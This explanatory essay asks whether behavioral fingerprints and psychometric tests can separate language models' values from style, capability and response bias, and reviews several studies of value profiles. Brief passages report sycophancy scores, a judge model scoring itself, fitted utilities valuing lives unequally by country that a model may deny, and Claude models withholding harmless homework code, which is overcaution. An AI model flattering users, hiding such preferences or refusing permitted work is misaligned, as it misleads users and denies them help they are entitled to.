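# Can behavioral fingerprints separate a language model's values from its style and capabilities?

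## What a value profile is and what else can shape it

A value profile is a set of scores, or a ranking, that shows how strongly a large language model favors different values. It can help developers check whether a model has the character they tried to give it, and help safety researchers check whether it leans toward harmful choices. Researchers infer the profile from what the model writes, such as answers to questionnaires, choices in dilemmas and advice to users. But these responses also depend on the model's writing style, what it refuses, how it uses a rating scale and how much it knows. Its values and these other traits all contribute to its behavioral fingerprint, a pattern in its outputs that is stable enough to tell it from other models, whatever causes the pattern.

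### One published fingerprint

In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) fingerprinted eighteen models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same 21 prompts for each. Some prompts tested reasoning, for instance about orbits in a universe where gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others tested whether a model answers a reworded question the same way, whether it recognizes an unanswerable question, and how much it tends to go along with a user who is wrong (sycophancy). The model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. For each answer, it received the prompt, the full response and a scoring guide, and returned a number with a short justification. The researchers combined the numbers by category, rescaled them from 0 to 1 and plotted them on a radar chart, which shows reasoning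 and sycophancy scores on the same polygon.

The larger models scored similarly on abstract and causal reasoning, but their sycophancy scores ranged from 1.00 (complete resistance) for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B to 0.25 for Grok-4. Pei and colleagues attribute this spread directly to deliberate training choices by the developers.

The score depends on only two prompts. In one, the user assumes the Earth is flat and wants a drone route to the Antarctic "ice wall". In the other, the user believes that France built the Eiffel Tower as a watchtower for the Franco-Prussian War. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, so one point on either answer moves the final score by 0.25. A model can also lose points for reasons other than deference. To correct the user about the Eiffel Tower, it has to know that construction began long after the war. Full marks also require the correction to come before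 any help, so a model that helps first and corrects afterward may lose a point.

Scores from the other guides can also reflect something besides the trait being measured. A refusal to answer a physics question scores 0, the same as an irrelevant reply, so a cautious model looks like a poor reasoner. The study also assigned each model a four-letter personality type modeled on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this popular test lacks robust validity even for people. Each letter was based on a single prompt. A wordy explanation of a technical term counted as "Extraverted", and declining to give a simple answer to a self-driving-car dilemma could count as "Feeling". Sixteen of the eighteen models came out as ISTJ or ESTJ, which Pei and colleagues attribute to shared training incentives. But the J came from a request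 for a three-day travel plan, where a day-by-day schedule counted as "Judging". Most writers would respond with that kind of schedule, so the prompt may explain the cluster as well as the training does.

The choice of judge can also shape a profile. Claude Opus 4.1 was both the judge and one of the eighteen models scored, and it gave itself a perfect 1.00 for resisting sycophancy. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the same score, so this doesn't prove favoritism, but there was no second judge to check the scores against. The character reports, which Claude also wrote, contain a clearer error. In the report on itself, Claude interpreted 1.00 as resistance to sycophancy and intellectual independence. In the report on Llama, it interpreted the same score as "maximum sycophancy" and warned that the model may be too deferential.

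### Values and their look-alikes

An everyday example helps show which of these causes count as values. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary of research on real conversations, mentions a worker who asks a chatbot how to handle a conflict with a boss. The reply may favor assertiveness or workplace harmony.

A language model's *value* is a tendency to favor one kind of outcome or consideration over another when they conflict, across situations and wordings. One reply that favors harmony is therefore weak evidence that the model values harmony. The model would also have to favor harmony in other situations, such as a tenant's quarrel with a landlord, and when the user rewords the original question.

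*Surface style* is how an answer is written, such as its length, formatting, word choice, hedging and tone, as opposed to what it recommends. Two models can both tell the worker to confront the boss, one in two blunt lines and the other in a page of warmly worded bullet points. Style is easily mistaken for character. For example, a model can write "I may be wrong" while remaining poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026, *Machine Psychometrics*). A judge that looks for modest phrases would credit this model with humility.

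*Capability* is how well a model can understand a question, foresee consequences and carry out its aims. Suppose a model advises a worker to confront their boss because it failed to foresee that the boss might fire the worker. Its advice looks assertive, but it may give as much weight to keeping the worker's job as a more cautious model does.

A *refusal habit* is a tendency to decline certain kinds of request or to send the user elsewhere. If a model answers every workplace question by advising the user to see a lawyer, its answers don't show whether it favors assertiveness or harmony. Refusals can express a value such as caution, but a scoring guide hides this if it converts them into low scores on some other quality.

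*Response bias* is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or to choose one labeled option, regardless of the question's content. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate it with two statements from a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. An anxious respondent agrees with the first statement and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who likes to agree agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues turn this contrast into a statistical model.

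Style, capability, refusal habits and response bias can each be a confound, because each could produce the same difference in scores that a difference in values would.

They are also enough to identify a model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words of each text were shuffled, and 73.1% when only formatting, such as headers and bold type, remained. Such formatting doesn't show whether a model prefers harmony. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, could even tell apart lightly adapted versions of the same underlying model.

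Security researchers use the word "fingerprint" without reference to values. In the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a behavior fingerprint is a pattern of responses that helps trace which model produced them or which model a copy came from. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents one based only on refusals. The internal activity that accompanies refusing stays stable when someone modifies a model, and it differs between independently built model families. Such a pattern can show where a model came from without explaining why it refuses. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) argue more generally that existing methods can tell models apart but cannot determine whether the differences reflect judgments about particular situations or general habits of responding.

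### Four ways of eliciting values

Most studies borrow their categories from human psychology. Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. The Big Five personality traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Only Schwartz's list concerns values in the strict sense, but researchers often measure values and traits with the same methods, and the same confounds affect both.

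In a **rating-scale questionnaire**, the model rates how well each statement describes it. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight models two versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures Schwartz's values on a scale from 1 to 6, and two versions of the Big Five Inventory, which uses a scale from 1 to 5. They presented each scale in both ascending and descending order, averaged the results, and then averaged the items for each value or trait. The method is inexpensive and makes it easy to compare models with people. But it relies on the model's description of itself, and the wording often reveals which quality is being tested, so a model can give the answer that sounds best.

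A **forced choice** requires the model to pick one of the options offered. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer, A or B. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a score to every outcome so that the gaps between scores predict how often the model picks one over another. Forced choices reveal trade-offs, which rating scales do not, because a respondent can rate every value as important. However, a model with no preference still has to produce a letter, and something other than a value may determine which. If the model has a consistent bias toward the letter A, pooling both orders turns it into an even split, which looks the same as indifference.

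With **free answers labeled by a judge**, the model writes as it normally would, and a person or another model labels the values in the text. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) applied a version of this method to hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. It counted as a value any normative consideration that a response states or demonstrates, and found 3,307. This method stays closer to ordinary use than any other, but users choose the topics, so the values that appear depend partly on what people ask.

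The labels need checking too. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took sample texts from two older datasets with value labels, asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, and compared the ratings with those people's measured values. Only 5% of the items in one dataset and 10% in the other matched their original labels. Han and colleagues blame annotator bias. A milder explanation for part of the gap is that a text can be about a value without appealing to people who hold it. Ye and colleagues cite a response arguing that wealthy people are not necessarily greedy. It was labeled "power", but annotators who valued conformity felt that it matched their own views.

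**Probabilities of prepared answers.** A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can measure how likely it is to give a certain answer without waiting for it to do so. Song and colleagues used the 520 prepared answers of the *Value Portrait* dataset, five for each of 104 real questions. GPT-4o had written them, and 681 people had rated them, about 46 per answer. An answer counts toward a value if people who score high on that value tend to find it similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.30. The model's score for a value *c* is then

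$$V(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\log P(a_{ij}\mid q_i)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions that have at least one answer tagged with the value, $m_i$ is the number of tagged answers to question $q_i$, and $P(a_{ij}\mid q_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $j$-th of those answers. The formula averages the log-probabilities within each question and then across questions. This method uses neither a rating scale nor a judge, but style can still affect the score. Every additional word lowers the probability of the whole text, so a value whose tagged answers are longer gets a lower score. When Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for length, some of the figures changed, but the main result, a wide gap between these profiles and the questionnaire profiles, remained. The method also needs access to a model's probabilities,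 so the study covered only open models.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a score measures anything, and their terms are useful here too. *Reliability* is the consistency of a result when the measurement is repeated. For example, Song and colleagues found that the long and short versions of the values questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Reliability is necessary, but it is easy to achieve without measuring values. A model that answered 4 to every statement would be perfectly consistent and reveal nothing about its values.

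*Convergent validity* requires that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. When Song and colleagues compared the longer questionnaire with the probabilities of prepared answers, the average correlation for the same ten values fell to 0.31. At least one of the two methods must be measuring something besides the model's values, but the correlation alone is not enough to identify which.

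A measure also needs *discriminant validity*, which means it should not track something it isn't supposed to measure. If the sycophancy scores of Pei and colleagues ranked the eighteen models in the same order as a history quiz, the Eiffel Tower question would be a likely cause, and the scores would be weak evidence of deference. Comparisons between models also require measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

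### Four views

Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about what a profile shows. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models' choices are too coherent to be accidents of the test and that they reveal real values. Meyer and colleagues argue that the profiles are largely products of the test, because response bias explains most of the difference between models. Kriegmair and Wulff argue that if many models judge the same large set of items repeatedly, statistics can separate what is distinctive in each model from its general habits of responding. A more skeptical view is that no record of behavior can separate values from ability on its own, because two models with different values can make the same choice if one predicts the consequences well and the other predicts them badly.

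## The view that profiles reveal real values

If a model has values, its choices should be consistent. A model that prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to a pet parrot should also prefer the horse to the parrot, even when it answers each question in a separate conversation. Mazeika and colleagues base their case for real values on this kind of consistency. Two other studies support the view. One compares how twelve models handle conflicts between good principles, and the other uses psychologists' checks for new personality tests on language models.

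### Choices that fit one ranking

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, 18 of them open, on their list of 500 outcomes. The list allows 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about all of them, so they began with a random batch, fitted provisional scores, and then chose mainly pairs whose outcomes had similar scores and had come up in few questions. In most experiments they asked each question ten times.

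The scores come from a Thurstonian model, a standard statistical model of choice. It assumes that the utility of an outcome, meaning how strongly the model favors it, varies from one answer to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that outcome $x$ wins against outcome $y$ is then $\Phi(z)$, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

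Suppose the horse has a mean utility of 1, the kayak has 0, and every variance is 1, a simplification that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses. The fraction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and $\Phi(0.71)$ is about 0.76, so the model should pick the horse over the kayak 76% of the time. If the parrot has a utility of −1, the model should also pick the kayak over the parrot 76% of the time. The formula then determines the rate for the last pair, and the model should pick the horse over the parrot 92% of the time.

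The fit is informative because its predictions can fail. Mazeika and colleagues held back some pairs of outcomes, used the fitted utilities to predict which outcome the model would prefer, and compared the predictions with its actual choices. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip. The same trends appeared when the researchers ranked the models by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

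The larger models were also more consistent about gambles. For example, their utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing came closer to the average of their utilities for the two outcomes. This held even when the question did not state the probabilities. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was to win.

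### Why the authors infer values

Models might instead be repeating opinions from their training text, which Mazeika and colleagues call "parroting". Their main reply is that there is no reason to expect opinions picked up from unrelated texts to form a single ranking, or to expect the value a model gives a gamble to equal the probability-weighted average of the values it gives the outcomes.

They also checked whether the ranking stays stable across wordings, as it must if it reflects a value. They put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, in different phrasings, with the options labeled "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B", and after long stretches of software code. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated rankings did not.

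The researchers also found evidence in the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced in a model. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. This suggests that a large model represents something like an outcome's utility when it reads about that outcome, before it is given another outcome to compare.

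A model would also be unlikely to state some of these preferences. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favoring any country's population when asked directly. If it were only repeating respectable opinions, its choices would presumably not favor one either.

The values may still come from the training text. The utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps. They claim that the utilities have the structure of a value system, whatever their source. But the convergence makes it harder to tell models apart by their values, because the models with the most coherent utilities are also the most alike.

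Answer-position habits are another possible problem, but Mazeika and colleagues interpret them as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. GPT-4o fell back on the letter only when the two options were close in value. They add that pooling both orders makes the utilities predict held-out choices much better. This is weaker evidence for their interpretation than the car example, since pooling would remove a meaningless letter habit just as well.

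### How far the consistency goes

Later studies have tested this consistency more strictly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered seven kinds of violation, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. A model passed a set only if a single ranking of the seven kinds matched the option it favored in every pair. The models passed 36 of 60 sets, or 60%. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12.

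The 40% failure rate is less damaging than it looks, because it is compatible with fairly rare cycles. Seven options form 35 groups of three, and a set fails if even one group contains a cycle. If each group independently had a 1% chance of containing a cycle, about 30% of sets would fail.

Wasson and colleagues' findings about order and averaging are harder to answer. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles in 26 of 30 cases. After averaging over both orders and six levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking, but these rankings matched none of those from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) points out that they treat the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. Only part of the criticism applies to Mazeika and colleagues, however,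 because they average over repetitions of the same pair of outcomes, whereas Wasson and colleagues average over different scenarios.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the same kind of preferences using outcomes from the Mazeika list. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often when it improves. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model met this standard in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. The standard is strict, because a drop of one answer in twenty anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But the middle model beat the largest in both conditions,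 so coherence does not consistently rise with scale within this family.

The most striking preferences may also come partly from the question format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared rating scales with and without a neutral midpoint. A ranking of countries by the value of their citizens' lives appeared when the researchers removed the midpoint. Defenders of forced choice can answer that an indifferent model should choose each option equally often once results from both orders of the options are pooled, so a stable ranking still shows a lean.

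The preference may be slight, though. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates from a curve, $U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$, where $N$ is the number of lives and $X$ is the country. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 for both countries, so the model responds only weakly to the number of lives. A difference of 0.46 between the two values of $b$ then produces an exchange rate of ten to one. But with the same difference and utility variances of 1, the model would choose the favored country only 63% of the time when the numbers are equal. "Ten American lives for one Japanese life" could therefore describe a mild preference and a weak response to numbers.

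The consistency is too great to be an accident of a few questions. Whether it shows values is less certain, partly because coherence may be a by-product of capability and fitted utilities may not guide action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between fitted utilities and action.

### Conflicts between good principles

Choosing between two letters is also very different from what models normally do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, studied full replies to realistic requests. They mainly wanted to find gaps in model specifications, the documents where developers describe how their models should behave. They argue that a model has more freedom to favor one value over another where its specification gives no guidance or contradicts itself.

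The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's conversations. Three models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, which sets task adherence against business optimization, a user has to address the board in 30 minutes. The user wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut computing costs by 50%. The models also wrote versions of each request that push toward one value or the other. The final collection held more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

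Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Asking a judge directly for a number gives unreliable scores, so they scored the replies in two steps. First, Claude 4 Opus wrote seven possible strategies for each value in a request, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely favorable). A model judge then matched each reply to the closest strategy. For task adherence, a 6 might mean writing the paragraph exactly as requested, and a 0 might mean refusing to write it.

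The disagreement on a request $x$ among a group of models $M$ is

$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\right)$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, and STD is the standard deviation. If six models score 1 and the other six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5. The researchers used this figure as their threshold for high disagreement, because it guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

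Many of these disagreements are about what to do, and they would remain if the replies were rewritten in another tone. When a user asked for a short sorting function for a programming assignment due the next day, three of the Claude models withheld the code and offered to help the user learn, while most of the other models treated the request as harmless. When an undecided voter demanded to know which presidential candidate to support, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris and GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden.

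Zhang and colleagues also found differences between developers. Claude models stood out for "ethical responsibility", Gemini for "emotional depth" and OpenAI's models for "efficiency and resource optimization". Other values, such as "business effectiveness", did not differ clearly by developer, although some models expressed them 4.5 times as often as others.

### A value or a short answer?

The researchers built these developer profiles from value labels, not from the 0 to 6 scores. Claude 4 Opus compared the twelve replies to each request and named, in its own words, the values each reply expressed more distinctively than the others. Software then assigned each label to the nearest of 26 categories, and the researchers counted the labels in each category.

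Style can affect the results of this procedure. If eleven models write a page each and the twelfth gives the same advice in three lines, the short reply is distinctive mainly because it is short, and the judge could easily call that "efficiency". It could likewise apply "emotional depth" to a reply that opens with two sentences of sympathy. Model judges can be sensitive to style, and this judge was one of the twelve models it was describing. The 26 categories also came from a classification of values in Claude's conversations.

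Defenders of the study can reply that the rubric scores an answer's strategy rather than its style. A curt refusal and a gentle one should match the same strategy, and an answer full of caveats does not give the user the guarantee they wanted, however warm it is. The instructions for writing the rubric support this, since they required strategies rather than details and required one value to vary while the other stayed fixed. This is a good defense of the disagreement measure, but it does not cover the developer profiles, because the rubric did not produce them.

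A later reanalysis partly closes this gap. In an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a researcher writing as Tim treated each request as a contest between its two values and used the rubric scores to decide the winner. Tim then ranked each model's values with a Bradley-Terry model, a method similar to chess ratings. Rankings based on 90% of the requests predicted the winners in the remaining 10% with accuracy ranging from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. Respect for copyright ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and low for Grok 4. Style is unlikely to explain that difference, because it concerns what a model agrees to do.

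The rubric has weaknesses of its own. The scoring instructions included the name of the model behind each reply, so the judge's expectations about Claude or Grok could have affected the scores. Some of the values are also matters of style. When Tim tested whether the rankings hold up in longer conversations, one of the twenty pairs was "dramatic craft" versus "narrative restraint". Even an accurate score on that pair could be a measure of how a model writes.

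The case that models really differ in values is therefore strongest where they do incompatible things, such as when one writes the code and another withholds it, and weakest for the labels "efficiency" and "emotional depth".

### Simulated respondents

Neither of these studies included the full set of reliability and validity checks that psychologists expect of a new test. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran these checks on eighteen models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge.

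The checks need many different respondents, and a model that answers once supplies only one. The researchers therefore used persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described person. They created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, one of which mentions mushroom ravioli and a job in an animal shelter, with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer scale. Each respondent answered two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and eleven tests of related qualities. The model saw each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

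Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, did far better than base models. For one instruction-tuned PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, the reliability figures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, where 1 is perfect. For the base model of the same size, they ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, but about zero for the base Llama 2 models. Passing these tests is more meaningful because some models fail them.

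Discriminant validity was more mixed. The researchers wanted the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average. The difference was 0.48 for GPT-4o but only 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the related tests, the results for conscientiousness bear most directly on values. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security, and in the largest PaLM model, conscientiousness correlated with these values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59.

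The study then compared the models' questionnaire scores with ordinary text they wrote. The researchers used adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" to set a trait at one of nine levels. They used 2,250 such prompts to have the largest model of each family write social media posts, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

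That comparison favors the models. A prompt that describes an extremely anxious person leads the model to agree with anxious statements and to write posts containing words like "stressed" and "nervous". The questionnaire and the posts match because both follow the same prompt. The prompts also range from extremely low to extremely high levels of a trait, and a wider range of respondents generally raises a correlation. Serapio-García and colleagues show that a questionnaire can detect the character a model is playing, and that the character carries over into its writing. But they measured differences between characters within one model. Those differences provide little evidence of what the model favors when no one has given it a character, which is the evidence needed to compare models.

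### What would have to be false

No single confound easily explains all of this evidence, so skeptics have to reject a different assumption in each study. Style cannot explain the choices in the Mazeika study, where each answer was one letter. Zhang and colleagues scored full replies, which a preference for the letter A cannot explain.

The fitted utilities would mislead only if thousands of separate choices fit together for some reason other than the model favoring some outcomes over others. The stress test would mislead only if the judge matched replies to strategies by something other than what the replies did. The personality results would mislead only if the link between questionnaire and text did not extend to the character a model has by default.

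The three studies also assume that a model favors the same things in real decisions as in test questions. If this is false, their findings can be accurate for their own data and still mislead anyone who uses a profile to predict what a model will do.

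## The view that profiles are largely artifacts of the test

Meyer and colleagues argue that consistent answers, on which the case for real values rests, are weaker evidence than they seem, because a habit of answering a certain way can be as consistent as a trait.

A study published in June 2026 gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. Each model answered in its default state, without a persona prompt, and counted as one respondent. The personality test was a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. The 24 risk instruments, which 1,507 people had completed, included questionnaires about impulsiveness and sensation seeking as well as tasks in which respondents choose between gambles. Counting each Big Five trait as a separate instrument, the study used 29 in total.

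### How reverse-keyed items separate trait from bias

On forward-keyed items, agreement indicates more of the trait, and on reverse-keyed items it indicates less. A trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while response bias pushes both in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as the sum of these influences:

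$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves a forward mean $F_i$ and a reverse mean $R_i$:

$$F_i=\theta_i+b_i \qquad\qquad R_i=2m-\theta_i+b_i$$

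Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait. Half the difference therefore gives an estimate of the trait, and half the sum gives an estimate of the bias:

$$\hat\theta_i=m+\frac{F_i-R_i}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b_i=\frac{F_i+R_i}{2}-m$$

Suppose two models take a test on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3.

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Response bias |
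|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

A test with only forward-keyed items gives both models 4.2. A test with only reverse-keyed items, scored so that a high number means more of the trait, gives Model A 2.2 and Model B 4.2. Model A's scores differ because it agrees with nearly everything, including statements that contradict each other. Its trait estimate is close to the midpoint, but whoever chooses the items can make it look high or low in the trait. Meyer and colleagues found shifts of this kind in real profiles, including those of leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

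### How much of the difference between models is bias

The same reasoning applies to a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means, and the correlation $\rho$ between the two means is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, $\rho$ is positive. Assume that trait and bias vary independently, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and ignore the noise. Then

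$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2}$$

and the share of the variation that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For people, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the Big Five, a bias share of 9 to 16%. For models, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, a bias share of 81 to 90%. Noise moves both bias shares toward 50%, so the true gap is probably wider.

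These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of a single model's answer is bias. If all 56 models had a trait level of exactly 4.2 and differed only in bias, the bias share would be 100%, yet half the difference between the means would still recover 4.2 for each model. Similar training could produce something close to this. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven instruments to nine models and found that they shared a profile, with high scores for agreeableness and fairness and low scores for dominance and moral disengagement. A high bias share may therefore mean that models are alike, rather than that they have no traits. Ranking them is still hard, because bias easily obscures small differences in the trait.

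### Why high reliability can mislead

Psychologists often judge a test by whether its items go together. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items $k$ and the average correlation $\bar r$ between pairs of items:

$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61. For a ten-item test, that gives an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. On instruments with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one of the gambling tasks.

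The collapse follows from the equations. Before computing alpha, a researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items so that high scores always mean more of the trait. This also flips the sign of the bias in those items, so forward items measure $\theta+b$ and reverse items measure $\theta-b$. The bias therefore makes items with the same keying correlate more positively and items with opposite keying correlate more negatively. A balanced test of ten items has 20 pairs with the same keying and 25 with opposite keying, so if respondents differ only in bias, the average correlation is slightly negative.

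Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The figure for models is less independent of the bias share than it may seem, because the equations predict that when bias dominates, the average correlation falls steeply as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rises. The figure is mainly useful as a warning about published work, since a high alpha on a forward-keyed test is almost no evidence of whether models differ in the trait.

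The finding is compatible with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported for some instruction-tuned models. Their respondents were 1,250 personas played by one model. If that model leans toward "agree" in every persona, the lean adds the same amount to every respondent's score and does not affect the correlations. The differences between respondents come mostly from the personas. Meyer and colleagues compared separate models, whose biases differ and so can affect the correlations.

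The researchers also tested simpler explanations. They varied whether a model saw earlier items, whether it wrote an answer or the researchers read its probabilities, and whether the scale ran in the usual direction. The correlation with reverse keying stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. Because models handle negation badly, they might misread reverse-keyed items that contain "not". Removing those items from the personality questionnaire changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by at most 0.08.

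Prompt formatting can have large effects too, at least in small models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's wording, the instructions, the test item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). Switching between two equivalent prompts typically shifted a model's answers by half a point to a full point on a five-point scale. For many items, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona. However, the personas were not written to differ on the Big Five, so the comparison may understate how much personas can affect answers.

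### Choices between gambles and stronger models

Response bias can distort choices as well as self-descriptions, because the risky option has to appear in some position. If the risky gamble is always option A, a model that favors A will appear to favor risk. Meyer and colleagues therefore treat the position of the risky option as the task's keying, and they found the same loss of consistency when they balanced the positions. On their index of average bias, models scored 0.51 on the risk instruments, which include questionnaires and tasks, and 0.30 on personality.

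One of the tasks is a poor test of this claim because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model with the same preferences would choose the same position every time, so the equations would count its real attitude to risk as response bias.

Proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for people, and Meyer and colleagues report that bias declines as capability rises. The headline share of 81 to 90% comes from a group of mostly open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, so it may overstate the problem for the models that most people use. The researchers considered ten proprietary models too few for standard statistical tests.

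All the models answered at temperature zero, so each always gave its most probable answer. This setting can exaggerate a slight lean. A model that assigns 51% to option A and 49% to option B will always answer A, just like a model that assigns 99% to A. The setting is unlikely to explain the results for open models, because the loss of consistency also appeared when the researchers read the probabilities directly. They could not check this for proprietary models, so some of the bias they measured in those models may come from the setting.

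### Whether the conclusion extends to values

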